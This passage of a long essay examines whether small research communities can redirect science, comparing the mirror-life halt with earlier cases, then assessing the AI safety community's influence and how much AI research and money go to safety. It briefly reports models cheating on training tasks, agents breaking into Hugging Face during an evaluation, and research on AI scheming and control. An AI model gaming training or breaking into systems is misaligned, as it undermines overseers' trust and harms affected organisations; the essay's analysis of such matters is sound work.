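The complaint about who sets the agenda has returned too. GESDA points out that public funders paid for the early research, while philanthropies and networks linked to concern about existential risk have supported much of the recent alarm. The source of the funding does not make the biology wrong, and the scientists who issued the warning invited others to scrutinise it. But a small network with strong prior views helped set the terms of the debate, and most countries have had little part in it.

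### What made a halt easier or harder

| | Fission, 1939–40 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Mirror life, 2024–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the field | A handful of laboratories in rival countries | Dozens of laboratories, with many more about to start | Very few groups |
| Who held the equipment | Universities, later governments | Any well-equipped biology laboratory | Specialists, none with all the parts |
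| Outside pressure | Approaching war | Scientific rivalry, then commerce | Some commercial interest in molecules, little in organisms |
| Had the work started? | Yes, with key results ready to print | Yes, with the basic method published | Only on components |
| Safer route | Secrecy, which other countries could refuse | Weakened bacteria and sealed rooms | Mirror molecules without organisms |

How hard it is to break ranks may matter more than how many people are involved. Joliot-Curie ended Szilárd's first campaign by sending a manuscript to a journal, and a biologist in 1974 could have broken the pause with equipment already in the laboratory. But the Congressional Research Service reports an estimate that creating mirror life within a decade would take money and effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. No single laboratory can defy the mirror-life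 warning alone, and funders would have many chances to refuse anyone who tried.

Mint attributes the mirror-life halt to five conditions, and suggests that it might have failed if any one had been missing. The community was small, no commercial money had gone into building the organisms, no state had staked its position on building them first, the pioneers were willing to give up their own work, and scientists agreed that nobody could contain the harm. The article contrasts this with AI, where calls for a pause have had less success.

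The recombinant DNA case suggests that a short pause needs less than this. In 1974 the field was larger and growing, and its pioneers wanted to resume their work. They felt able to do so because they came to think they could contain the harm. Mint's conditions may be closer to what a permanent halt requires, though three cases are too few to show which of the five conditions matter most.

The Center on Long-Term Risk lists two helpful factors that Mint leaves out, support from gatekeepers such as journals and the prospect that government will step in. Gatekeepers were involved in all three cases. American journals enforced secrecy in 1940, the NIH enforced the guidelines of 1976, and US agencies now have to refuse grants for mirror organisms. Scientists could start the restraint by themselves, but it lasted longer when someone who controlled money or publication adopted it. Some supporters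 of the warning about mirror life seem to agree, writing in Think Global Health that "scientific self-restraint is not enough".

A halt can also redirect a field if people take up other work in place of what they stopped. Asilomar changed how biologists did their experiments more than what they studied, and some of its safeguards became normal practice. MacKenzie and colleagues have proposed detecting mirror organisms with dyes that emit differently polarised light depending on the handedness of what they bind to. They could test the method on ordinary biological material, without making anything dangerous. Such work would probably not exist if the 38 scientists had not warned about mirror life.

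The mirror-life halt has not yet been seriously tested, because no one could have built the organism by 2026 anyway. Biologists were able to find out whether the danger from *E. coli* was real, but this will be difficult for mirror life because the most worrying claims are about how a complete mirror bacterium would behave in the world. Meanwhile, useful research in related areas continues. According to the Straits Times article, researchers at Adamala's university reported in 2026 that they had assembled a synthetic cell from non-living parts that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. They made it from ordinary molecules and were not trying to build mirror life. But a working synthetic cell is the first step towards a mirror one, and each advance makes it easier for someone to break the halt.

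## What a small community concerned about AI risk has changed in AI research

The people who claim that a few researchers can redirect AI are themselves a small group, and they have been trying to do it for more than twenty years. They have had different degrees of success in changing what AI researchers discuss, what those researchers study and what companies build.

### From one institute to teams inside companies

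In its early years the Singularity Institute reached people mostly through Yudkowsky's writing, including a long Harry Potter fan fiction. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many prominent safety researchers credit his work with their decision to join the field. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) reached a much wider public and won praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. By then Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was also warning about AI risk, and in 2016 he founded a research centre on it at the University of California, Berkeley.

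In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought together leading AI researchers and people who feared advanced AI. Musk pledged $10 million soon afterwards, and that summer the institute granted part of it to 37 research projects. Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grant that year.

Members of the community were involved early in the companies that now lead the industry. Shane Legg gave talks about the risks of advanced AI before he co-founded the London laboratory DeepMind. Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* describes how Yudkowsky introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to Peter Thiel, whose firm became an early investor. Musk and Sam Altman, who both said they feared where AI was heading, helped found OpenAI in 2015. Dario Amodei, lead author of the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), led much of OpenAI's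 research before he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021.

These companies did safety research alongside capabilities research. Richard Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* (2026) that when he joined DeepMind in 2018, Legg had recently set up two teams. One worked on safety. The other tried to build AI with human-level abilities, and some of Ngo's friends there called it the "danger team". Both teams struggled to recruit because few people at DeepMind took human-level AI seriously.

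Training programmes came later. The best known, MATS, pairs people early in their careers with experienced safety researchers. Transformer reports that applications rose about twentyfold in three years and that MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. In July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", so some of the pressure on the industry now comes from its own staff.

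### Extinction as a respectable topic

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics thought the community "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies language models at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion of it to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. In 2015 Andrew Ng said that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

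Some of this change took deliberate work. A commenter on Ngo's essay, who worked in DeepMind's communications and policy department from 2018, says that researchers whom journalists asked about existential risk were supposed to call it science-fiction alarmism and then talk about health or climate. Relaxing this rule took months of internal campaigning. According to the commenter, the resistance came from middle managers, who did not know enough about the technology to see that the concern was plausible.

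Researchers' private opinions seem to have changed much less. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016 and again in 2023. Both times, the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent. The comparison is rough because most people contacted did not reply and the conferences grew substantially between the surveys, but it suggests that many researchers already thought the risk was real and later felt freer to say so.

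The idea of AI risk would have come up without the community. Burden and colleagues trace it to I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines could leave human intelligence far behind. They say that Bostrom's book and the success of deep learning together attracted talent and money to safety research, so the two causes are hard to separate. Hinton said he changed his mind in 2023 largely because of what language models could do. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo on LessWrong, argues similarly about the whole field that theory alone was always going to have trouble persuading machine-learning researchers, and that strong evidence arrived only when models began to cheat on their training tasks.

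If the community had never existed, ChatGPT would still have alarmed people in 2022, but they would probably have worried mostly about jobs, cheating and false news, because nobody would have spent twenty years working out why a capable machine might resist its owners. The community's effect on what people discuss is therefore fairly large, even though much of the concern came from events such as ChatGPT's release.

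### Learning from human feedback

In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Amodei, Legg and two colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for teaching a machine a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. A second program, the *reward model*, learned to score the clips so that the scores predicted people's choices. If clip A scores *a* and clip B scores *b*, then

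P(a person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, it predicts a 73 percent chance that a person will pick A. If people pick A less often than that, training moves the scores closer together. The robot then practised whatever earned high scores, and it learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons.

Learning from human feedback also works on text. OpenAI used it in early 2022 to train GPT-3, a language model, to follow instructions, and released ChatGPT that November. DeepMind and Anthropic did similar work, and the method became a standard step in making a chatbot.

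It is harder to say what would have happened without the 2017 paper. Other researchers had trained machines on human preferences years earlier. LaMDA, a chatbot that Google announced in 2021, learned from people's ratings of sample conversations without reinforcement learning. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good dialogues instead.

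Ngo finds this unconvincing. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on human feedback, to those of a model more than a hundred times as large. By his reading, the larger model had already learned from good examples. Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, pointed out to him that the smaller model had trained on the preferences of those same raters, which probably flattered it. Ngo also quotes Hassabis, who had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, but concluded that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

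Every company that wanted to sell a chatbot had a reason to look for a method like this, so another group would probably have found it, or something nearly as good, within a few years. The safety researchers changed what companies build, but probably only by introducing the method a few years sooner. They didn't have to persuade anyone to give anything up, because the method made the product better. Companies adopted the training rule Muon for a similar reason, because it halved their computing bill.

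The result was only partly what they wanted. Christiano, Leike and Geoffrey Irving, who worked on similar ideas at OpenAI, saw human feedback as a first step towards supervising systems whose work is too difficult for people to check. Ngo says the next step never really happened, and that Anthropic instead had AI models do more and more of the checking.

### Interpretability

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out, part by part, how a trained network computes its answers. Chris Olah did much of the early work at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Researchers found small parts of language models called induction heads. If the name "Katja Grace" has appeared in a text and the model is predicting the word after a second "Katja", an induction head finds the earlier "Katja", picks out the word that followed it and makes "Grace" more likely.

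Mechanistic interpretability is the community's best example of redirecting research in universities. Companies had less commercial reason to pay for it than for human feedback, so the community's influence is easier to see. Academics who study language had been examining the insides of their models for years, but in smaller numbers and under other names. In a 2024 paper quoted in Transformer, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained why some of them took up mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." A few enthusiasts and funders had drawn in the students, and the professors followed.

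Whether they chose the right direction is disputed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them. Language researchers complained that newcomers ignored the established conferences and kept rediscovering known methods. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a comment to Ngo that many interpretability researchers think their field is unhealthy and full of illusory progress.

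In late 2025 Transformer reported that Google DeepMind was in effect pulling back from some of this work. The company's interpretability team had spent much of its time on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into thousands of pieces in the hope that each will correspond to one concept. In March 2025 the team reported that a much simpler method was better at spotting harmful requests. It later moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards narrower interpretability problems on which it could measure progress. A few people at a few organisations had made the more ambitious goal fashionable, and a field that depends on so few people can change direction again just as quickly.

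### Ngo's argument that the community mainly sped AI up

Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind and later joined OpenAI, says the community planned to advance safety faster than capabilities but has mostly done the reverse. He includes himself in much of his criticism.

His main example is language models. At OpenAI, Amodei pushed to scale up GPT-1 into GPT-2 and then GPT-3, partly because he thought safety researchers needed a model good enough to discuss human values with. Irving recalled that when the models did not follow instructions, the team decided to "just make the language models stronger". In 2021 John Schulman argued that WebGPT, a model that could search the internet, would help safety because being able to look things up would make a model more honest. Several safety researchers joined the project, and a team member later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

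DeepMind's leaders thought a machine would need something like a body, at least in a simulated world, to become intelligent, and they paid little attention to the first GPT models. Then Irving arrived from OpenAI and argued that language already contains what people have learned from living in the world. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started DeepMind's first large language model, Gopher, and he later led the work on a chatbot trained with human feedback. Anthropic's first paper presented a general-purpose assistant as a laboratory for alignment. Ngo objects that the company was building the assistant to have something to align.

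People defended much of this work by pointing to an *overhang*, a gap between what AI could do with existing resources and what anyone has yet made it do. They argued that if developers leave easy improvements unmade, someone may later make them all at once, causing a sudden jump that would be more dangerous than steady progress. Making those improvements now would therefore slow progress later. Ngo replies that this argument works only if something else is holding AI back. One person speeds up algorithms and assumes computing power will be the limit, while another raises money for computing power and assumes algorithms will be. Once enough people reason this way, nothing is left to slow progress.

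Ngo calls a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals *pessimization*. He claims that people who keep doing this should not have great power, and neither should a community that never holds them accountable. He does not claim to know that faster AI has been bad for the world, because he doesn't trust anyone to make the comparisons needed to know that. In his view, the label "alignment research" no longer shows whether a project is useful. He wants people to state in advance which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit publicly when those beliefs turn out to be wrong.

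He planned five posts and said the last would discuss four strategies that he expects to repeat the old mistakes. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes the list:

- persuading the US government to take human-level AI much more seriously
- doing safety research that closely resembles capabilities research, especially building AI systems to do it
- trusting Anthropic too much, as people once trusted OpenAI
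- conforming on politics at the expense of clear thinking, as the community once did with mainstream machine learning

Parts of the history rest on Ngo's memory and on what colleagues told him. Christiano told him that Mallaby was wrong to say Christiano had supported scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo withdrew a criticism of Amodei after new evidence appeared. Ngo also has a stake in his argument, because it favours research like agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, which he now works on. But there is little doubt about the central facts: people who had come to AI because they feared it led work on large language models at three competing companies.

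If Ngo is right, a few dedicated people can redirect AI, but the claim fails at its fourth premise because the change was not the one the group intended.

### Would it have happened anyway?

One reply to Ngo is that other people would have built these systems. Google published the transformer, the design behind GPT, in 2017, and large research groups at Google, Facebook and Nvidia were not particularly concerned about extinction. Ngo partly agrees. He rejects the journalist Karen Hao's view that only OpenAI could have produced large language models, because computing was getting cheaper for everyone. But he argues that the people whom safety researchers feared would build them were often other safety researchers at rival companies.

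At a guess, the community brought capable chatbots forward by one to three years. Google had LaMDA before ChatGPT appeared, so it is hard to believe that chatbots would have taken ten years longer without it. The same reasoning applies to the benefits of the community's work. One commenter said that people who defend speed tend to assume that the good effects of their work would not have happened otherwise but the bad effects would have. If Google would have built a chatbot by 2024 anyway, it would probably also have found a way to make it polite and obedient.

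Critics and defenders also compare the community's record with different alternatives. One commenter on Ngo's essay argued that the fair comparison is with a world in which the community did not exist. Another thought the community had plausibly done worse than it would have with obvious alternatives, such as staying out of capabilities work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that making advanced AI safe takes 50 research results, and that researchers will have 20 of them when AI becomes dangerous in 2032. Without the community, AI would become dangerous in 2040, and researchers would have 10 results by then. If the community's members had done only safety research, AI would become dangerous in 2038, and researchers would have 35. The community's record is then better than the first commenter's alternative but well short of the second's.

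A simpler explanation for the imbalance is that capabilities research was easier. Anyone who tells the world that a technology will be enormously powerful will inspire some people to build it. If so, the community might have sped up AI even with better judgement and more honest leaders. It might have avoided this by keeping quiet, but then it could not have warned anyone.

### Are careful developers better?

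Another defence is that somebody was going to lead the industry, and it is better if that person worries about extinction. Commenters on Ngo's essay pointed out that the heads of the main companies have publicly acknowledged the danger, which helps anyone asking a government to act. With other leaders, the industry would have called the fear ridiculous.

This defence works only if careful developers behave differently even when doing so means giving something up. Ngo credits Anthropic with holding back its chatbot Claude until after ChatGPT came out. He also argues that Amodei's earlier push at OpenAI helped create the race that Anthropic now says it must join.

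*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* doubts that the community ever had the influence Ngo's criticism assumes. It lists six power struggles at OpenAI, including Musk's departure and the failed attempt to dismiss Altman, and counts only two as victories for people concerned with safety. In the most recent, the company's nonprofit parent kept special powers over safety and security after pressure from state attorneys general, former employees and others. An agreement among the three most safety-minded companies might not have slowed the industry either, because other companies were only months behind. By one index of AI ability, an openly available model from Meta was one point behind Anthropic's best in July 2024, and a year later Musk's company xAI had caught up with one of OpenAI's leading models.

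Jan Kulveit, who leads a safety research group in Prague, raised a different problem, that nobody gives researchers credit for withholding advances. In early 2023 his group discussed several ways of getting more out of language models, such as giving them space to write down intermediate steps, and decided not to publish them. The group then had trouble keeping staff and finding money, though its funding has since improved. Researchers who advance capabilities become well known and attract funding, so over time they can make up more of the community's visible leaders even if no one becomes less honest.

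### Has the practical approach worked?

Much of the dispute concerns Christiano's approach to safety. He expected developers to reach very capable AI by extending existing methods, without fundamental new ideas about intelligence, and wanted safety researchers to work on those methods. Yudkowsky and his colleagues thought a much deeper theory was necessary. Ngo grants that Christiano's prediction has held up well and that progress has been more gradual than Yudkowsky expected, but he does not think this proves that Christiano's research strategy was right.

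Marks defended the strategy in an exchange with Ngo. He wrote that current systems could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. They also write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor, and they can help with some tasks that have no clear right answer, including parts of safety research. He thinks safety researchers deserve some credit for this, although he now considers the arguments from overhangs weak. Ngo replied that things had gone better than expected mostly because of luck.

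*How hard a problem is alignment* says its author has become less pessimistic over the past five years, because of both how language models turned out and progress in aligning them. It guesses that the work is 10 to 20 percent done and doubts that the rest will be finished in time.

A method that makes a chatbot pleasant to talk to may not restrain a system that can act on its own. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July.

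Commenters reminded Ngo that Yudkowsky, usually a severe critic of such work, had praised an early paper on training models to summarise text with human feedback. Yudkowsky liked it because the researchers had foreseen that the method would break down if they pushed it too hard, and had measured when it did. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards seeing the research as a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight. It should probably move other readers too, because if one of the strictest critics did not see the harm coming, the researchers can hardly have ignored an obvious warning.

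### A small circle of funders and friends

Transformer argues that the safety community is too closed. Much of its money comes from a few donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The largest is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder. People move between AI companies, the groups that test their models and those groups' funders. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. He later headed safety at the US government's AI standards centre. Many of these people also live near each other, share offices and date one another.

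Much of the community's research never goes through peer review, in which independent specialists check a paper before publication. Some of it first appears on the online forum LessWrong. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities had given him for avoiding academic publication. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, did not know how to write academic papers, and were too busy.

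In a 2025 paper quoted in Transformer, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI "scheming" (systems secretly pursuing goals of their own) with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers so badly wanted the animals to talk that they read too much into their gestures. People who already believe that AI will turn on its makers could make the same mistake, especially if everyone who checks their work shares that belief.

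The community's main defence is that it has no time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months in AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also poor, partly because overworked reviewers hand the job to chatbots. Close ties also save time, because people do not have to investigate applicants they already know.

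A new specialty usually needs some of this closeness. The phage group also depended on a few funders, one summer school and constant conversation among friends. But its members worked on viruses that multiply in half an hour, so they usually discovered their mistakes quickly. A safety researcher who is wrong about how a future system will behave may not find out for ten years, and by then a generation of students may have learned the same mistake.

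Ngo has nearly the opposite complaint. He thinks the community lost its clarity by seeking approval from mainstream machine learning, and he admires researchers who kept their distance. Both criticisms could be right if the community has been open to influence from companies and prestigious laboratories but not from critics with nothing to offer it.

Conflicts of interest are easier to fix than the influence of friendships. A former OpenAI researcher told the publication Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for publishing claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its dangers. Funders could pay specialists with no ties to the companies or the community to check important results within a week or two, which is much faster than conference review.

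## How much research goes to existential risk, and how much has been asked for

Estimates of safety's share of AI research range from about 2 percent to more than 8 percent, while its estimated share of AI spending is far below 1 percent. The estimates differ because people count different things (papers, staff, money or computing) and define safety research differently. Almost all the careful counts cover AI safety rather than existential risk as a whole, and much of the research they include concerns ordinary faults, such as a car's camera misreading a road sign.

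### Papers

In 2013, Bostrom published a comparison of paper counts that covered existential risk as a whole. He searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found far more papers on dung beetles and on *Star Trek* than on human extinction. A search like this misses relevant work that uses other terms, such as a study of how nuclear war would affect harvests, so it is better evidence of how rarely academics wrote about extinction as a subject than of how little relevant research they did.

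The most widely used estimates for AI come from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 AI safety papers from 2017 to 2022, roughly 2 percent of all AI research. A year later, *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. The number published each year roughly quadrupled over that period, but the share was still about 2 percent because the rest of AI research was growing too.

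To get these numbers, ETO's staff labelled a sample of articles, and ETO then trained a program to apply the same definition to the rest. The definition covers research on making AI systems do their intended job, with minimal side effects, in real-world conditions. It includes work on biased data, noisy images and explaining a program's decisions. It leaves out indirect effects, such as the possibility that widespread use of AI could destabilise governments, and usually leaves out public policy. This makes it both too broad and too narrow for measuring research on existential risk, since it includes papers on unfair hiring software but probably excludes papers on how rivalry between states could lead to a catastrophe.

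No definition of AI safety research would satisfy everyone. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI counts. They find it appealing but inconsistent with how people in the field talk, partly because many of them use "AI safety" only for work on catastrophic risks from future systems.

A rough estimate from ETO's newer data puts safety's share of AI research at a little under 3 percent. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, or 21 percent of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly a tenth of AI research in English, which implies about 2 million AI articles altogether. The inputs are rounded and ETO has changed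 its database, so the rise from 2 percent may not be real.

Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that safety made up 5 percent of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 and 1 percent of Chinese ones. Semafor also notes that ETO's parent organisation has received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, which wants more safety research. The funding is less of a worry because ETO defined safety research broadly, which makes the field look less neglected.

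Safety research has grown much faster at the leading machine-learning conferences. A language model classified all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 onwards, using their titles and abstracts. It classed 0.3 percent of papers as safety research in 2019, 1.5 percent in 2023, 6.1 percent in 2025 and 8.3 percent in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS. This definition of safety is narrower than ETO's because it excludes fairness and general reliability. The share is still higher than ETO's, partly because the years are later and partly because ETO's total includes a lot of applied work, such as programs that read medical scans, that seldom appears at these conferences.

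The growth is more striking because the conferences have also expanded. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which analyses 69,290 papers from ten conferences and treats safety and ethics as separate subjects, counts 1,898 papers at NeurIPS in 2020 and 5,286 in 2025.

What counts as safety research also changes over time. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that papers on learning from human feedback rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as people stopped regarding it as a safety topic. Dropping a subject from the count once everyone adopts it will understate what safety researchers have contributed, but keeping it will include a lot of work meant only to make chatbots more pleasant.

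Research inside companies is harder to count because companies choose what to publish. Semafor noted that OpenAI was not among the major contributors in ETO's data. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to classify the companies' own publications by title. It compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's blog posts with Google DeepMind's index of papers, and warns that blog posts and index entries are not equivalent. The index probably gives a better idea of how researchers spend their time.

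The often quoted ratio of 1 to 49 is the same as 2 percent. Its origin is unclear, because Ruthenis did not explain in *Reshaping the AI Industry* how it was calculated. It cannot have come from ETO's estimate, which appeared two years later. The ratio describes amounts of research, so it does not mean that one AI researcher in 50 works on safety. Hinton was presumably not reporting a count when he told a Toronto conference in 2023 that 99 very smart people were trying to make AI better for every one trying to stop it taking over.

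### People

Stephen McAleese estimated in 2022 that about 300 people worked on technical AI safety and 100 on related questions such as governance. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put these numbers at 600 and 500. All four figures are full-time equivalents, so a lecturer who spends one day a week on safety counts as a fifth of a full-time worker.

McAleese estimates how many people work on safety at each organisation in the field. Commenters questioned his choices, especially for the non-technical group. One objected to counting everybody at research centres with broader interests, and asked why the list included Google DeepMind but not Anthropic or OpenAI. McAleese replied that he had guessed the fraction of staff working on safety at each organisation, and might have guessed too high for some. The increase from 100 to 500 may therefore be partly a result of how he counted. He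 also suspected that safety research had grown faster at universities than at the organisations he tracks, which would make his total too low.

Nobody has counted everyone in AI as carefully, so any share can only be a rough estimate. OpenAI alone had about 3,000 employees in 2025, though many of them did no research. Olson roughly estimated staffing at the AI companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, and thought their investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" compared with their spending on more powerful systems.

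### Money and computing

Estimates of AI safety funding usually add up grants from the main donors. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $40 million for 2019 and Ord's range of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* instead adds up the budgets of organisations that explicitly aim to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. It leaves out related work in mainstream computer science because it is hard to tell which of that work is relevant.

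Funding has grown since then. Transformer reported in late 2025 that Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, or a little over $100 million a year. Some of that pays for training and policy work rather than research. Britain has been one of the larger government funders. Its AI Security Institute has had a budget of about £66 million a year, much of it for testing models, and in July 2025 the institute and several partners opened a £15 million fund for alignment research.

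Stanford's AI Index for 2025 put corporate investment in AI at $252 billion in 2024, so Coefficient Giving's yearly grants amount to about 0.04 percent of it. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance because the $252 billion includes takeovers, which don't fund research, and the grants don't include what companies spend on their own safety teams. If each of McAleese's 1,100 people costs $300,000 a year, they cost $330 million, or 0.13 percent of the $252 billion.

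Computing is the least known of the four. In April 2025 CBS News asked the leading AI companies how much of their computing went to safety research, and none gave a number. A low share would not prove neglect, because someone studying how a finished model works may need only a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it. Other safety research, such as testing whether one large model can supervise another, needs much more.

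### How the boundary changes the answer

Suppose a company invests $20 billion a year in AI, with $4 billion going to research and the rest to data centres and other costs. These numbers are invented.

| What the company counts as safety research | Yearly cost | Share of research | Share of all investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing catastrophes from advanced AI | $40 million | 1% | 0.2% |
| The above, plus preventing misuse and making models follow instructions | $200 million | 5% | 1% |
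| All of the above, plus general reliability, security and fairness | $600 million | 15% | 3% |

The company could say that 15 percent of its research is on safety, a critic could say that 0.2 percent of its investment is, and both would be right. To keep a promise to spend a third of its research budget on safety, the company would need about $1.3 billion. That is roughly double what it spends now under the broadest definition of safety research, and 33 times what it spends under the narrowest.

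### Safety research by people who don't call it that

In 2020 the researcher Gavin Leech argued that people worried about AI risk were overlooking a great deal of useful work at universities. They counted organisations set up to prevent a catastrophe, but many academics were studying robustness, transparency and other problems that a safe advanced AI would also have to overcome. He estimated the relevant share of academic AI research as

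(C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

where C is the share of AI research that aims at capabilities, and S the share that aims at the safety of current systems. CS is the fraction of capabilities research that also helps with current safety, and SL is the fraction of current safety research that also helps with advanced AI.

Suppose, with invented values, that C is 90 percent, S is 2 percent, and CS and SL are both 10 percent. The result is 0.009 + 0.002, or 1.1 percent. Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academics worked on AI. If the number was 90,000, then 1.1 percent is the equivalent of 990 academics doing relevant work. He then assumed that work not aimed at advanced AI was 80 percent less useful, which leaves the equivalent of 198 specialists. That is more than the roughly 110 researchers in a review of explicit safety work from 2019.

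The answer depends on how much to discount work by academics outside the explicit safety community. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, replied that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else are unlikely to help much with the core problems. He guessed that the explicit safety community did about 70 percent of the work, weighted by value. Another commenter could imagine that work done without the real problem in mind loses anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of its value. At a 98 percent loss, the 990 academics would be worth about 20 specialists.

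Some replies gave technical reasons for a steep discount. Formal methods can prove that a program meets a specification, but nobody knows how to write a specification for "doesn't manipulate us". One commenter, who worked on AI for hospitals, thought at least 90 percent of research on explaining AI decisions did little to reveal how the systems work, because much of it aims to make users trust the systems. Others said that nearly every problem gets indirect help, as research on ageing does from the rest of biomedicine. If so, counting such help makes every problem look less neglected and may not change their ranking.

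Leech thought the extra work probably did not change the priority of AI safety, which would still be tiny beside capabilities research. He also predicted that universities could eventually do far more safety research than the original community, and judging by the conference papers, he seems to have been right. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 that could be checked in 2026.

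The same papers also give his critics some support. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 were on interpretability and 457 on training models to behave as intended. Only 34 were on scheming and deception, and nine on control, which means preventing harm from an AI that may be working against its operators. The actual gap is smaller, because much of the work on scheming, deception and control appears outside conferences, but it still fits Bostrom's worry about convenient topics.

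### At least one third

In May 2024 Bengio, Hinton and colleagues published an article in *Science* calling on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were on safety. The proposal had already appeared in a 2023 draft. In October 2023 a group of Western and Chinese scientists, including Bengio, also asked leading developers to spend at least a third, and asked governments to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion. In 2025 Hinton told CBS News that companies should use about a third of their computing for safety research. This is a different request, because a company may divide its computing differently from its budget.

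Many AI researchers want more safety research, but the surveys do not show what share of research it should get. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed machine-learning researchers and found that 68 percent wanted the field to give safety a higher priority, compared with 47 percent in a similar survey from 2016. Some of the rise may come from a change in definition, because the later survey defined safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which few engineers would oppose. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the figure was about 70 percent. Someone who wanted to raise safety from 2 percent of research to 4 percent would give the same answer as someone who wanted to raise it to 33 percent.

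The *Science* article does not derive its figure of one third. Its main justification is that safety funding should be "comparable" to funding for capabilities. The two would be equal if another third went to capabilities and the rest to other work. If everything else went to capabilities, they would get twice as much as safety. The article does explain why companies left alone will probably spend too little on safety. They keep the profits from moving quickly, while the public bears much of the harm if something goes wrong. This is a good argument for spending more than companies would choose to, but it would support 10 percent or 50 percent equally well. Choosing a number requires an estimate of how much each extra dollar reduces the risk, which researchers try to provide with models of optimal spending.

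A round number is still useful because people can remember it and a legislator can put it in a bill. A one-third share would also make safety a major activity, even if the best share is different. But the article's list of safety problems is broad, including robustness, interpretability and testing for dangerous abilities. A company could therefore report a large increase by classing most of its reliability work as safety, without starting any new projects.

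### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to a new team led by Sutskever and Leike. The team's goal was to find out within four years how to control AI much more capable than people.

Those last words made the promise smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing in the first year, then 200, 400 and 800 in the next three, it would have 1,500 units in total. A fifth of the original supply is 20 units, and using that much every year would take 80 units, or about 5 percent of the total. If the company meant 20 units in total over the four years, the share would be 1.3 percent.

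The team seems not to have received even that. Leike resigned in May 2024, just after Sutskever, and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team. The same month, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more processors and had never come close to providing the promised 20 percent, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team. Those sources were anonymous and some may have had grievances, but Leike's public statement supports their claim that the team was short of compute.

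OpenAI had not said how it would measure the 20 percent, or who would check. A useful pledge would at least specify the total, whether it grows with the company, and what counts as safety research. It would also have to separate research from emergency measures. A company that pauses a training run after an accident restrains its capabilities research for a while, but its safety research grows only if safety researchers get the freed processors.

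## Calculating how much should be spent

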